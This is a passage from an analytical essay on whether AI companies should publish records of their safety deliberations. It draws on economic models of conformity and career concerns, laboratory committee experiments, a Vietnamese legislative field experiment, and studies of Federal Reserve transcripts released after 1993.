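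For AI companies, this position means strict rules about what a company must do, audits to check compliance, and protection for employees who report violations. Someone who knew that an executive had suppressed a test result could tell a regulator, while the company's ordinary discussions would stay private. The protection has to cover reports to someone outside the company, since a complaint made only to management may achieve nothing. It works better against misconduct than against bad judgment, because if a committee gradually talks itself into ignoring a risk, nobody may notice anything to report.

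Mullins said in his testimony, "Our actions matter, not our deliberations." He could make this argument because traders could detect a change in the Fed's policy by 11:30 on the morning it happened. But an AI company can use a powerful new model internally for months without anyone outside noticing. So a company that wants to keep its discussions private should disclose more about its actions than most companies do now.

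### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Critics object that results come too late to be a safeguard when a mistake may be irreversible. The Fed can reverse a bad interest-rate decision, but a company can't recall a model the public has downloaded. Good results can also mislead, because a reckless company may have been lucky. Even Greenspan said that much of the Fed's success consisted of crises that didn't happen, which are hard for an outsider to count.

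Defenders of privacy reply that the danger makes frank discussion even more important. Greenspan argued that committee members needed to discuss alternatives freely to minimise the chance of a policy error, and that a serious error could threaten the whole economy. If fear of publication leads a biologist to keep her doubts to herself, a company may make the mistake the public most wants it to avoid. Releasing a transcript five years later wouldn't prevent that mistake, so somebody would have to act earlier, for example by requiring independent tests.

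This is a good argument against publishing delayed transcripts. It is less persuasive against a decision record that a company publishes before it releases a model, because outsiders could read the main objection while there was still time to act, and the company would not have to quote the discussion.

The American constitution is a useful precedent because its drafters meant it to be hard to change. Elster thinks concern for the common good matters more in a constitutional assembly than in an ordinary legislature, where a later majority can reverse a bad decision. The delegates worked in private, but the constitution couldn't take effect until enough states had ratified it, and Americans publicly debated the text for months. AI companies have nothing like ratification. Even if Larkfield had published its decision record on the day it was dated, outsiders would have had only five days to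 object.

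## Why being observed can improve or silence a committee

People disagree about publishing deliberations partly because they disagree about how participants behave when they know others will read the record. Supporters of transcripts expect a discipline effect, in which people prepare better and work harder. Greenspan and Mullins expected a conformity effect, in which people hold back dissent and follow the leader or the majority. Both effects could occur in the same meeting. Economists have worked out when conformity is likely, and a few experiments have tested their predictions.

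Their models assume that people have career concerns, meaning they want to look competent to whoever decides on their future jobs. A safety researcher at an AI company, for example, may want a promotion or a job at a rival. She wants the company to make the right decision, but she also wants to look clever, and these aims sometimes conflict.

### Watching the decision and watching the result

In early models of this kind, people work harder when an employer can see more of their performance. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) sets effort aside and asks whether an expert will act on what she knows. He distinguishes between seeing the expert's decision and seeing its outcome. It helps if the employer sees the outcome, because the expert has to be right to look competent, but if the employer also sees the decision, her advice can get worse.

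His simplest example is easy to apply to AI. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The evaluator is equally likely to be able or ordinary, and doesn't know which she is. An able evaluator always recognises a dangerous model, but her impression of a safe one is right only half the time. An ordinary evaluator's impression is right half the time for either kind of model.

If the evaluator's employer learns only whether she was right, she does best by reporting her honest impression, which is correct five times in eight. If the employer also sees what she said, she can protect her reputation by calling every model dangerous, whatever she really thinks. Calling a dangerous model safe would show that she is ordinary, because an able evaluator would have noticed the danger. Calling a safe model dangerous reveals nothing about her ability, because able and ordinary evaluators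 both do that half the time. Her reports therefore become worthless, and she is right only half the time.

Conformity in this example produces false alarms. At another company, calling a worry overblown might seem clever. In either case, people ignore their own evidence and say what they think a capable person would say.

The problem goes away if able evaluators are also good at recognising safe models. With the other numbers unchanged, an evaluator will report honestly if able evaluators recognise at least 75% of safe models. Revealing her report then does no harm and helps the employer judge her ability.

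Prat also finds that an employer has the most reason to promise secrecy in the same cases where it would learn the most from breaking that promise. At an AI company, staff may not trust a promise to keep transcripts private if they foresee that many people would want to read them after a serious accident.

As possible support for his theory, Prat cites a finding that American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds. Pension fund managers explain their strategy to the companies that hire them, whereas mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. But the two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

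### A member who disagrees with the chair

An invented example shows how the pressure works. A committee has to judge whether a model is safe to release, and the two possible answers are equally likely. The chair speaks first and is right 80% of the time. The next member is either able, and right 90% of the time, or ordinary, and right 60% of the time. She is equally likely to be either and doesn't know which. Given the true answer, the members' errors are independent. Outsiders read the record and take what she said at face value.

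An able member agrees with the chair 74% of the time, either because both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or because both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). An ordinary member agrees 56% of the time, so agreement is a sign of ability. An outsider who reads that the member agreed raises the estimated chance that she is able from 50% to 57% (0.74 / (0.74 + 0.56)). If she dissented, the estimate falls to 37%.

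Her reputation is therefore 0.20 better if she agrees with the chair, even when her own evidence points the other way. She may also tell herself that her silence does no harm, because if she is the only person whose evidence contradicts the chair's, the chair still has a 57% chance of being right.

But suppose a second member with the same odds also privately disagrees with the chair. If both say so, the probability that the chair is wrong rises to 0.69, and the committee should overrule the chair. If both stay quiet, nobody learns that they shared a doubt. A committee that always follows its chair is right 80% of the time. If both members speak honestly and the committee overrules the chair whenever both dissent, it would be right about 86% of the time.

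The example assumes that outsiders are somewhat naive. If they knew that members always agreed with the chair, they would learn nothing from agreement, and the estimate would stay at 0.50. In Prat's model, conformity can still persist even though the employer understands the expert's incentives, because nobody gains by speaking up if observers assume that the rare dissenter is less able.

### Why a delay can help

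A record published after the outcome is known gives outsiders a better way to judge the member, because they no longer need the chair's opinion as a guide. If she was right, they put the chance that she is able at 0.60, and if she was wrong, at 0.20. Before she speaks, a member whose evidence contradicts the chair's can expect these results on average:

| When the record appears | Estimate if she agrees | Estimate if she dissents | Reward for agreeing |
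|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome is known | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| After the outcome is known | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

The delayed record removes most of the reward for agreeing, but some remains because the chair is better informed than the average member, so agreeing is still safer. A member who cares even moderately about the decision might accept a loss of 0.06 to say what she thinks. If the chair were right only 70% of the time, she would gain 0.05 by dissenting under the delayed record but still lose about 0.13 under an immediate one.

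Prat reaches a similar conclusion: "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." He therefore thinks institutions shouldn't reveal a decision, or the intention to make one, before people can observe its consequences. He notes that Sweden, which has the world's oldest freedom of information law, doesn't let citizens see the working papers behind a decision until the government has carried it out.

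This reason for delay is separate from protecting secrets, and it implies a different lag. The record should be published when the outcome is clear, which might take three months for a disputed test and several years for a change in strategy. Some outcomes never become clear, as when a company holds back a model and no disaster follows. Outsiders then have to judge the member by whether they agreed with the chair, however long the company waits.

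Judging people by outcomes can also make them reckless about unlikely disasters. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that when one kind of error does much more harm than another, an expert who expects others to see the consequences may make worse decisions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of helping somebody cause a catastrophe. That may be an excellent reason to wait, but an evaluator who wants events to prove her right will call the model safe, because she will usually turn out to look right.

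Even when publication is delayed, the chief executive hears a member's dissent immediately and may decide on that member's promotion long before any outsider reads about it. *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) models committees whose members care about their reputation with one another and never learn whether they decided correctly. This may be closer to many safety decisions than Prat's model. Keeping the record secret won't make everyone candid, because members still judge one another in a private meeting.

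### Looking united, and voting in secret

A committee may also want to protect its collective reputation. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee whose members exchange information and then vote on a project. The members care about both the project and looking well informed, which leads them to appear united to outsiders.

In the invented example, two able members reach the same conclusion 82% of the time, compared with 52% for two ordinary ones. If outsiders know only that two members disagreed, they lower their estimate of the probability that each is able from 0.50 to 0.40. If they know only that the two agreed, they raise it to 0.56. Both members, including the one who was right, therefore gain by hiding a disagreement.

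Visser and Swank also find that concern for reputation makes the unconventional decision more attractive. A committee that departs from the obvious choice appears to have seen strong evidence and agreed on it, which makes all its members look well informed. This could favour a delay at a company that nearly always launches on time, or a risky release at a cautious one.

Visser and Swank show that members also manipulate information if their preferences differ considerably from those of the person with the decisive vote. If the chief executive decides, a safety researcher who thinks the executive cares too little about risk might exaggerate a worrying result, and a product manager might play it down. Even an accurate record of the meeting would then contain these distortions.

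Publishing transcripts makes it harder for a committee to maintain a united front. However, Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that members will respond by holding informal pre-meetings that nobody records.

*Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) models votes by committee members who can't talk beforehand. In the model, if votes are secret, outsiders judge every member by the group's decision. This pushes members towards whichever result the voting rule favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, members vote against it more often than they otherwise would. Publishing individual votes removes this effect and makes reforms more likely to pass. But secret voting can produce better decisions than open voting if the committee has the right voting rule.

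If Levy's result carries over to AI companies, the effect of secret ballots depends on what happens when a committee can't agree. If a safety committee needs a two-thirds vote to stop a release, secret ballots would make members even more reluctant to stop it. If the release itself needs two-thirds approval, secret ballots would make them more cautious about releasing. A company that keeps votes private should therefore choose the default carefully.

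### Committees in a laboratory

These theories are hard to test on real committees because researchers can't see what each member privately knew or how able they were. The studies of the Fed's transcripts all face this problem. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, avoided it by creating committees in a laboratory in Zurich, with 132 students who each played 20 rounds.

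In each round, two students formed a committee and a third observed them. The committee had to decide whether a hidden jar was blue or red. Each member had a 25% chance of learning the true colour. Members who didn't learn it got a hint that was right only 55% of the time. The members told each other which colour they had seen, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose red only if both voted for it, so blue was the default.

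The observer then learned the true colour and estimated how likely it was that a member was well informed. Members' pay depended entirely on this estimate. Fehrler and Hughes varied how much of the process the observer could see:

| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue (the default) | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's decision | 28% | 26% | 27% |
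| The decision and each member's vote | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| The decision, the votes and the discussion | 16% | 51% | 33% |

Committee members who knew nobody was watching their discussion almost always told each other the truth about how well informed they were. When an observer could read the chat, only half of members mentioned how well informed they were. Four-fifths of those who did claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were lies.

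Being watched also made members stubborn. In the secret condition, a poorly informed member always gave way to a partner who claimed to be well informed and had seen the other colour. When the observer watched everything, fewer than half gave way, because changing their vote would suggest they hadn't known the answer. Giving way in that situation cost them only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average.

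A delay wouldn't have solved this problem, because the observers already knew the true colour when they judged the members, much like outsiders reading a record after the outcome is clear. Delay reduces a member's incentive to follow the chair more than it reduces her incentive to hide that her first opinion was a guess.

Fehrler and Hughes also tested committees that published each member's vote but kept the discussion private. They had predicted that these committees would do as well as the secret ones, but the error rates were close to those of the fully observed committees. About a fifth of the well-informed members lied to their partners about which colour they had seen. These members could safely vote for the right colour themselves, and they lost nothing by misleading a partner. Ambitious colleagues at an AI company could similarly withhold useful evidence if a published vote were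 their main chance to stand out.

Whether observation did harm depended on the default. Watched committees found it harder to agree on red, so they made more mistakes when the jar was red and fewer when it was blue. If an AI company releases a model only when everyone on a committee approves, a similar effect would make it release fewer dangerous models and delay more safe ones. If everyone has to agree to stop a release, the same effect would let more dangerous models through. (Levy's model has secrecy favouring the default, the opposite of what happened here, but her members can't talk to one another before they vote.)

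The experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from discipline, because members had nothing to prepare, couldn't gather more evidence, and earned no money for a correct decision. But people who decide whether to release an AI model can study the test results beforehand, and most presumably care whether the model hurts anyone.

### Publicity for Vietnamese legislators

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) reports a field experiment in Vietnam that tested publicity on people whose careers were at stake. The researchers worked with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, to publicise the activity of 144 randomly chosen delegates in the National Assembly. The other 318 delegates in the sample served as a comparison. Each chosen delegate got a web page with transcripts of their questions to ministers and a scorecard that included the number of critical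 questions. The newspaper updated the pages daily during the session of May and June 2010.

On average, the publicity had no detectable effect on how many questions delegates asked or how critical they were. Malesky and colleagues then compared provinces with different levels of internet access, since a web page matters more where more people can read it. In places with about eight internet subscriptions per 100 people, the level in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, publicised delegates asked roughly one fewer question than the comparison group, relative to the previous session. The share of their questions that were critical fell by more than 12 percentage points. Both falls were smaller when measured against the delegates' average over five earlier sessions.

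The same delegates gave more speeches in debates on draft laws, which require preparation but rarely embarrass a minister. Publicity seems to have made delegates work harder on safe subjects and say less on sensitive ones. An AI company that published its meetings might similarly get well-researched remarks about evaluation methods and fewer questions about why the chief executive promised a launch date.

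Publicised delegates were also about 10% less likely to keep their seats at the next election. Officials largely control who can stand, and they renominated fewer of these delegates. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had responded to the pages. The effect may be different where the public decides who keeps a seat. Malesky and colleagues cite a Ugandan pilot study in which members of parliament who received public scorecards were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions.

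Transcripts of the Vietnamese sessions were already public before the experiment, but in documents of 200 pages or more. The researchers and several assistants needed over a month to count what each delegate had said. The experiment mostly made existing records easier to use. Software can now do much of that work in minutes, so a company's published transcript may have a significant effect even if it is long and dull.

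The evidence that publicity silenced delegates is open to dispute. Anderson (2013) points out in *Sunshine works*, a World Bank paper, that the publicised delegates differed from the others before the experiment began. He reads the results as predicting a positive but statistically insignificant effect in the conditions under which more than 80% of delegates work. Malesky and colleagues themselves call the comparison between provinces more speculative, because they couldn't assign internet access at random. The lack of an average effect is the firmer result, and it counts against the view that publicity always improves or always ruins a debate.

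### Which audiences make people think

Psychologists have studied the related question of how people reason when they expect to justify themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and found that accountability helps when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most other forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He added that people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

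*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment on how people cope with different audiences. People who know what the audience thinks, and haven't yet taken a position, can save effort by agreeing with it. If they don't know what it thinks, they have to consider several possible objections and become more self-critical. Those who have already committed to a position put their effort into defending it.

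In other experiments, people who expected to answer to an unknown audience remembered evidence better. When judging a legal case, they also stopped giving too much weight to the evidence they had heard first. But *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability had no significant effect on people's moral judgments.

Most of this research used laboratory tasks, and companies may be different. *Do the Right Thing* describes a study in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes stressed what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information.

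These findings give some support to announcing a disclosure rule well in advance. If staff know before they read the test results that a respected outsider will examine their reasoning, they have a reason to look for weaknesses in it. If the company decides to publish only after people have taken sides, they will probably defend what they said. An embedded evaluator whose opinion staff can't predict may be a better audience than the general public, because staff could guess fairly easily what would anger a newspaper or frighten a large customer.

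### How closely a company's meeting fits

An AI company's leadership meetings have several of the conditions for conformity. The participants are specialists with careers to protect, and they know much more than outsiders do. The chief executive's views are usually well known and may come up early in the discussion. As in Vietnam, a critical remark would often embarrass the people with the most power over the speaker's future. If the company has already announced a launch date, its leaders also have a public position to defend.

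The models fit AI organizations poorly in other ways. They mostly assume that each person is judged by one audience with one idea of ability, whereas an AI researcher has many possible employers. A published objection might hurt her prospects with the chief executive but improve them with an evaluation group or a more cautious rival, especially if she turns out to be right. Putting names in the record could therefore encourage her to dissent, while a product manager who hopes to run the company one day may feel only pressure to agree.

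Company leaders work together for years and learn firsthand who is competent, so a single meeting may affect anyone's reputation less than it does in a laboratory experiment. Leaders who own shares may also have a financial reason to keep quiet about a danger, whether or not anyone reads the minutes.

Without settling any of this, a company can reduce the pressure to conform by having members write down their views before the chair speaks. In the invented example, a member who doesn't know the chair's opinion can't choose to agree with it. She will match the chair 65% of the time if she reports her real view and 35% if she reports the opposite, so honesty is best for her reputation even if the company publishes the record the same day.

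## What happened to Federal Reserve debate after transcripts became public

The Federal Reserve offers closer evidence than students in a laboratory or legislators in Vietnam, because its policymakers are specialists, like the people who run an AI company. Before the Fed's transcripts came to light in October 1993, most FOMC members believed their exact words would stay private. Afterwards they expected the public to read their words one day, so researchers can compare what members said before and after.

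### Why 1993 works as a natural experiment

Economists call an event like this a natural experiment, because something outside the researchers' control changed one condition and left much else unchanged. Alan Greenspan chaired the FOMC from 1987 to 2006, the agenda kept roughly the same order, and many members served both before and after the change. The pressure for the change came from Congress, so the timing didn't depend on how well the committee was debating. Transcripts are released after five years, when the remarks no longer move markets, so if members spoke more carefully, they were probably thinking of their reputations.

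The experiment is flawed because it covers one committee and one change, and the economy and the committee's membership were changing too. A few members already knew about the transcripts, and the Fed did not promise to release future ones until 1995, so no single meeting marks a clean break between secrecy and publicity. Fed staff also began lightly editing the transcripts only after 1993. If they removed brief interruptions, the transcripts would make the later meetings look more orderly than they were.

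### Fewer open disagreements with the chair

The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts of 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997. At each one, Greenspan, the chair, proposed an interest rate, the other participants responded in turn, and the voting members voted. Meade recorded whether each person agreed with the proposal, wanted a higher rate or wanted a lower one, and compared this with any official vote that person cast. This let her measure disagreement that didn't appear in the votes, because a member could argue against Greenspan's proposal and then vote for it.

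Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these data to test whether publicity made members more reluctant to dissent. They found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. Their earlier working paper (2004) reported a similar change in opinions on the committee's "bias", its indication of where rates might go next.

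They also checked whether releasing transcripts changed how people voted. It shouldn't have, because the Fed published official votes both before and after 1993, and in their statistical model it didn't.

The unadjusted counts are harder to interpret. Swank and colleagues tallied Meade's data for voting members, leaving out 1993 itself. Subtracting the governors from their totals gives the figures for the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks:

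| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed aloud with the chair | 48 | 27 |
| – governors | 17 | 5 |
| – bank presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Voted against the chair | 35 | 13 |
| – governors | 16 | 2 |
| – bank presidents | 19 | 11 |
| Disagreed aloud, then voted with the chair | 27 | 16 |

Spoken disagreement fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%. But official dissents, which were already public, fell even more steeply, from 11% to 4%. Something other than the transcripts was evidently reducing disagreement, so the case against publicity depends on how well Meade and Stasavage's adjustments accounted for this other cause.

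They also expected members to become more consistent, since a published transcript would expose anyone who argued one way and voted the other. Such cases became rarer, but mainly because members voiced less disagreement. Among those who disagreed aloud, the share who then voted with Greenspan barely changed, from 56% to 59%.

Gardner and Woolley raise further doubts. Disagreement with Greenspan was already low and fell only slightly, and new appointments had added moderates to the committee. Greenspan may also have worked harder to get agreement.

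### What newer members did differently

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) avoids some of these problems by comparing members with one another. The comparison relies on career concerns. Someone new to the Fed still has a reputation to make, while outsiders already know a good deal about a colleague who has worked there for 20 years. Publicity should therefore affect the newcomer more, whereas a recession or a more forceful chair should affect how everyone talks.

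Hansen and colleagues also separate two parts of each meeting. In the economic discussion, members took turns presenting views they had spent weeks preparing, and Greenspan said little. In the policy discussion, he opened with his preferred rate and everyone else had to react. They expected to find the discipline effect mainly in the economic discussion, where preparation counts, and the conformity effect in the policy discussion, where members had a leader to follow.

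#### Turning talk into data

The two discussions contain 26,645 statements from Greenspan's years as chair. To measure their content, Hansen and colleagues used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Nobody tells it which subjects to look for. It treats each topic as a list of words with probabilities attached, and each statement as a mixture of topics. The chance that any given word in a statement is, say, "inflation" is then:

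chance of the word = sum over all topics of (topic's share of the statement × word's probability within that topic)

Suppose a member devotes 60% of a statement to a topic in which one word in ten is "inflation", and 40% to a topic in which it is one word in a hundred. The expected share of "inflation" in the statement is then 6.4% (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01). In practice, the program starts with the words people used and estimates the topics and shares that best account for them.

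Hansen and colleagues settled on 40 topics, most of which they could recognise as subjects such as trade or commodity prices. They then used Meade's coding to find which topics went with disagreement, and used the topics each member talked about to estimate how likely that member was to be dissenting. They also measured how closely each member's topics matched the committee's average, and counted words, statements, questions and numbers.

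A simple comparison of the four years before and after the change shows that the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion afterward, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The use of numbers rose by 45%. Members seem to have read out longer speeches and interrupted each other less.

Hansen and colleagues don't put much weight on these averages, partly because of the editing and partly because central banking was changing anyway. For example, an influential 1993 paper by the economist John Taylor may have made discussions of monetary policy more technical everywhere.

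#### The comparison with experienced colleagues

Their main test follows the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts came to light. It allows for each member's usual way of speaking and for whatever made a particular meeting unusual, then asks whether experience made a different amount of difference after 1993:

measure = member's usual level + meeting's usual level + a × experience + b × experience (after the change only) + unexplained variation

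Experience is the number of years a member had worked in the Federal Reserve System, and the result of interest is b. If b is negative for the use of numbers, for example, less experienced members increased their use of numbers more than their colleagues did. Hansen and colleagues express the results as the change in a newer member relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed:

| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
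|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Time on topics about data | +24% | No clear change |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | No clear change | +9% |
| Similarity to the committee's topics | −1% to −7% | +5.5% on one of three measures |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not estimated | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, newer members brought more data and raised subjects their colleagues weren't discussing, which suggests they had prepared more. In the policy discussion they still quoted more numbers, but they spoke up less often, kept to a narrower set of subjects and sounded less like dissenters.

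Some of these large percentage falls are small in absolute terms. The 52% fall in questions is about half a question per meeting, and the 34% fall in statements is between one and two statements per meeting. Still, a single question can matter a great deal if it exposes a mistake.

The evidence for conformity is weaker than it appears in the table. The 3.5% result is not statistically significant when the topic model uses 70 topics, the number that best fits the transcripts. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade's original coding of who disagreed instead of their own estimate, they also found no significant difference between newer and experienced members.

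The evidence for discipline also has a weakness. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis on meetings held before the real change, pretending that it had happened in October 1990. They should have found no effect, and nearly all the results were statistically insignificant. But the estimate for numbers used in the economic discussion was 47.5%, almost the same as the real result of 48%. They attributed this to chance, and the pretend change produced no matching rise in time spent on data topics. Still, the similarity makes the 48% figure less convincing by itself.

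Comparing members with each other would also fail to detect an increase in caution if publicity had affected newcomers and veterans equally.

### Whether newer members gained influence

Hansen and colleagues had found that publicity seemed to make newer members better informed but also less willing to speak their minds. To weigh the two effects, they examined whether other members took up the subjects that newer members raised. If a member's remarks become more informative, others should start discussing the same subjects.

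They borrowed the method from PageRank, Google's system for ranking web pages, which ranks a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. For every pair of members, they compared the topics one person raised in the economic discussion with those the other raised later, in the policy discussion. A close match counts as a strong link. A member scores highly by having strong links to colleagues who also score highly, so all the scores have to be calculated together. They also compared the policy discussion at each meeting with the one at the next.

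After 1993, the influence of newer members rose relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience. It rose by 2% to 7% within a meeting, depending on how Hansen and colleagues measured similarity, and by 1% to 6% from one meeting to the next. Newer members' influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues consider this result particularly important because the committee rarely, if ever, adopted a policy Greenspan opposed. They conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

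The scores count against the most pessimistic view of publicity. If newer members had responded by saying nothing of substance, their topics should have become worse at predicting what others discussed later, but they became better.

But Greenspan could discuss a member's topic without being persuaded by her. If a new member warned about inflation and Greenspan spent five minutes explaining why she was wrong, her score would go up. A well-informed member might also raise a subject shortly before Greenspan would have raised it anyway.

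Conformity could even raise the scores from one meeting to the next, because the remarks of a member who sticks to the committee's usual subjects will tend to resemble the next meeting's discussion. This objection applies less to the comparison within a meeting, since newer members were bringing less common subjects to the economic discussion. But that comparison offers only weak evidence of greater influence on Greenspan, since only one of its three versions is even marginally significant.

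The method's main limitation is that it can only count the words people spoke, so it misses any serious doubt a member kept to herself.

Hansen and colleagues say their results don't show that monetary policy improved. They advise publishing the parts of a meeting where people deliver prepared views and protecting the parts where they think aloud, which is also the Bank of England's policy.

### Debate before the meeting

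Members could also have moved the frank discussion elsewhere. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models why they would want to. In the model, three people decide whether to change an interest rate. An able member always reads the economy correctly, and an ordinary one only guesses. Nobody knows which kind they are, and they all care about both the decision and looking able.

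Suppose a change is justified only when all three favour it. As in Visser and Swank's model, a committee that meets in secret looks abler if it makes the change. Where p is the chance that a member is able, outsiders revise it after a change to:

p × (1 + p)² / (1 + 3p²)

With p at 0.50, this comes to 0.64, but it falls to 0.46 if the committee leaves the rate alone. When members are split two to one, that gap can tempt the committee to change the rate anyway.

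Publishing the discussion removes that temptation because outsiders can see the split. But the members still dislike being seen to disagree, and they can avoid it by settling the matter in a pre-meeting and then agreeing on the record. If everyone attends the pre-meeting, the public learns no more than it did when meetings were secret. If only some attend, they may make the decision without hearing what the others know. Swank and colleagues find that this is typically worse than keeping the committee's meetings secret, although outsiders do get a clearer idea of where the different groups stand.

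The FOMC could easily split in this way, because the governors work together in Washington and the presidents of the regional banks are spread across the country. Greenspan predicted in 1993 that publicity would encourage one-on-one discussions before meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later confirmed in a memoir quoted by Swank and colleagues that such conversations took place. He wrote that Greenspan at first visited governors individually before each FOMC meeting. Greenspan later used the Board's own meeting on the previous day, which the bank presidents did not attend, to tell the governors which way he was leaning. Meyer remembered that meeting as "a much truer give-and-take" than the prepared presentations that followed.

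The counts of disagreement fit this account. Between the two periods, spoken dissent fell by 71% among governors but by only 29% among bank presidents. Swank and colleagues also considered whether setting interest rates had become easier. They found that the committee departed from the hint it had given at its previous meeting at five meetings in the earlier period and eight in the later one, so by that measure policy hadn't become more predictable.

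Meyer joined the Board in 1996, so he couldn't say from experience whether these conversations began after 1993 or had always taken place. He had only heard from others that meetings used to be more spontaneous.

Hansen and colleagues doubt that pre-meetings explain their findings. The Fed broadly follows a federal open-meetings law that would rule out an unofficial gathering of the whole committee, and the results became stronger when the researchers left out every governor except Greenspan. This is good evidence that something changed among the bank presidents, but the governors may still have been settling their differences in advance.

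An AI company would find pre-meetings even easier to arrange. Its executives mostly work in the same building, message each other all day, and have no open-meetings law to follow. Outside directors and anyone who joined the committee to provide an independent view would be the most likely to miss the real discussion.

### Evidence of little harm, or even a benefit

Gardner and Woolley measured reasoning instead of disagreement. They compiled a list of words and phrases that people use when they give reasons or assess evidence, then counted the sentences that contained at least one of them in every meeting from 1978 to 2007. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% afterwards.

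The rise began around August 1987, when Greenspan became chair, six years before anyone outside the Fed knew about the transcripts, so it is weak evidence that publicity improved the debate. When Gardner and Woolley controlled for who was in the chair, the state of the economy, how long members had served and several other influences, they found that releasing the transcripts had no significant effect in either direction. They did find an immediate change in informal language, such as contractions, but it mostly faded.

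Gardner and Woolley's measure can't distinguish a speech that gives many reasons from an exchange in which somebody answers an objection. Members could have given as many reasons as before while asking fewer questions, which would make the result compatible with the more scripted meetings that Hansen and colleagues describe. But the studies do conflict on turn-taking. Gardner and Woolley found no change in how often a new speaker took over, whereas Hansen and colleagues found fewer and longer contributions to the policy discussion. The studies cover different periods, and Gardner and Woolley analysed whole meetings, not just that discussion.

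#### Estimating the cost of career concerns

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for publicity, but that evidence is also the most dependent on assumptions. The study covers 5,570 recommendations that members made in 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. In that period, 22% of spoken recommendations differed from the final decision but only 7% of formal votes did, which confirms that votes hide a lot of disagreement. After transcripts became public, disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points for the average governor and by less than half that for the average bank president.

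They then tried to work out whether members were making better or worse recommendations. In their model, the economy is either in a boom, which calls for higher rates, or in a recession, which calls for lower ones. Each member has some private evidence about which it is. She recommends higher rates if:

chance of a boom, given her evidence ≥ her own threshold + (weight she puts on reputation × reputation she expects to gain by recommending lower rates)

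The threshold reflects her leanings. A member who worries mostly about inflation might recommend higher rates when a boom is only 40% likely, while one who worries about unemployment might want to be 60% sure. The natural experiment helps separate these leanings from concern for reputation. Making transcripts public shouldn't change a member's views about inflation, but it does change how a recommendation affects her reputation. After estimating both, Iaryczower and colleagues could set the weight on reputation to zero and calculate what each member would have recommended if she hadn't cared what outsiders thought.

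On balance, career concerns made correct recommendations slightly more likely. They led to more mistakes in booms and fewer in recessions, and the effects were much larger once transcripts were public. Iaryczower and colleagues also calculated how the committee would have done if transcripts had been public, or secret, for the whole period. In their calculations, the committee did better throughout with public transcripts, assuming the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

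The main reason is that members wanted to look like unbiased experts. Those who usually favoured higher rates became more willing to recommend lower ones, and vice versa. The benefit of this moderation outweighed the harm from other distortions, including a tendency for members to try to look clever by contradicting what outsiders expected.

At an AI company, publishing deliberations might similarly restrain both the executive who always wants to launch and the researcher who always wants to wait. But the benefit depends on how the public weighs releasing a dangerous model against delaying a safe one. Someone who thinks the first mistake is far worse might not want the cautious researcher to sound more moderate.

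The estimates also rest on a strong assumption about what makes a recommendation correct. Iaryczower and colleagues inferred the likely state of the economy from forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations, rather than judging those recommendations against later inflation and unemployment. Their model also assumes that members act on their private evidence without learning from one another's arguments. It can therefore show how publicity might change a member's recommendation, but not what a committee loses when someone withholds an awkward fact.

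### The governors who stopped dissenting

The longest record of disagreement at the Fed is the count of official dissents, which *Making sense of dissents* (Thornton and Wheelock, 2014) traces from 1936 to 2013. Governors dissented 208 times and bank presidents 241 times between 1957 and 2013, according to figures from that research cited in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020). From 1994 to 2013, however, bank presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes.

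Given the timing, the transcripts may have contributed to the change, but only indirectly, because the public could already see how governors voted. Calomiris and Mamaysky suggest one possible explanation, which is that governors have become expert at settling potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting so that they don't show up in the vote.

Economic conditions are another possible explanation, but not a very good one. Dissents rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and unemployment were both unusually high, but Thornton and Wheelock found no correlation between dissents and either one at other times. Growing agreement among economists is another. As the Richmond Fed explains, they now generally accept that a central bank can't permanently lower unemployment by tolerating more inflation, which was still disputed in the 1970s. This agreement would remove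 some reasons to dissent, although it should have affected bank presidents as well as governors.

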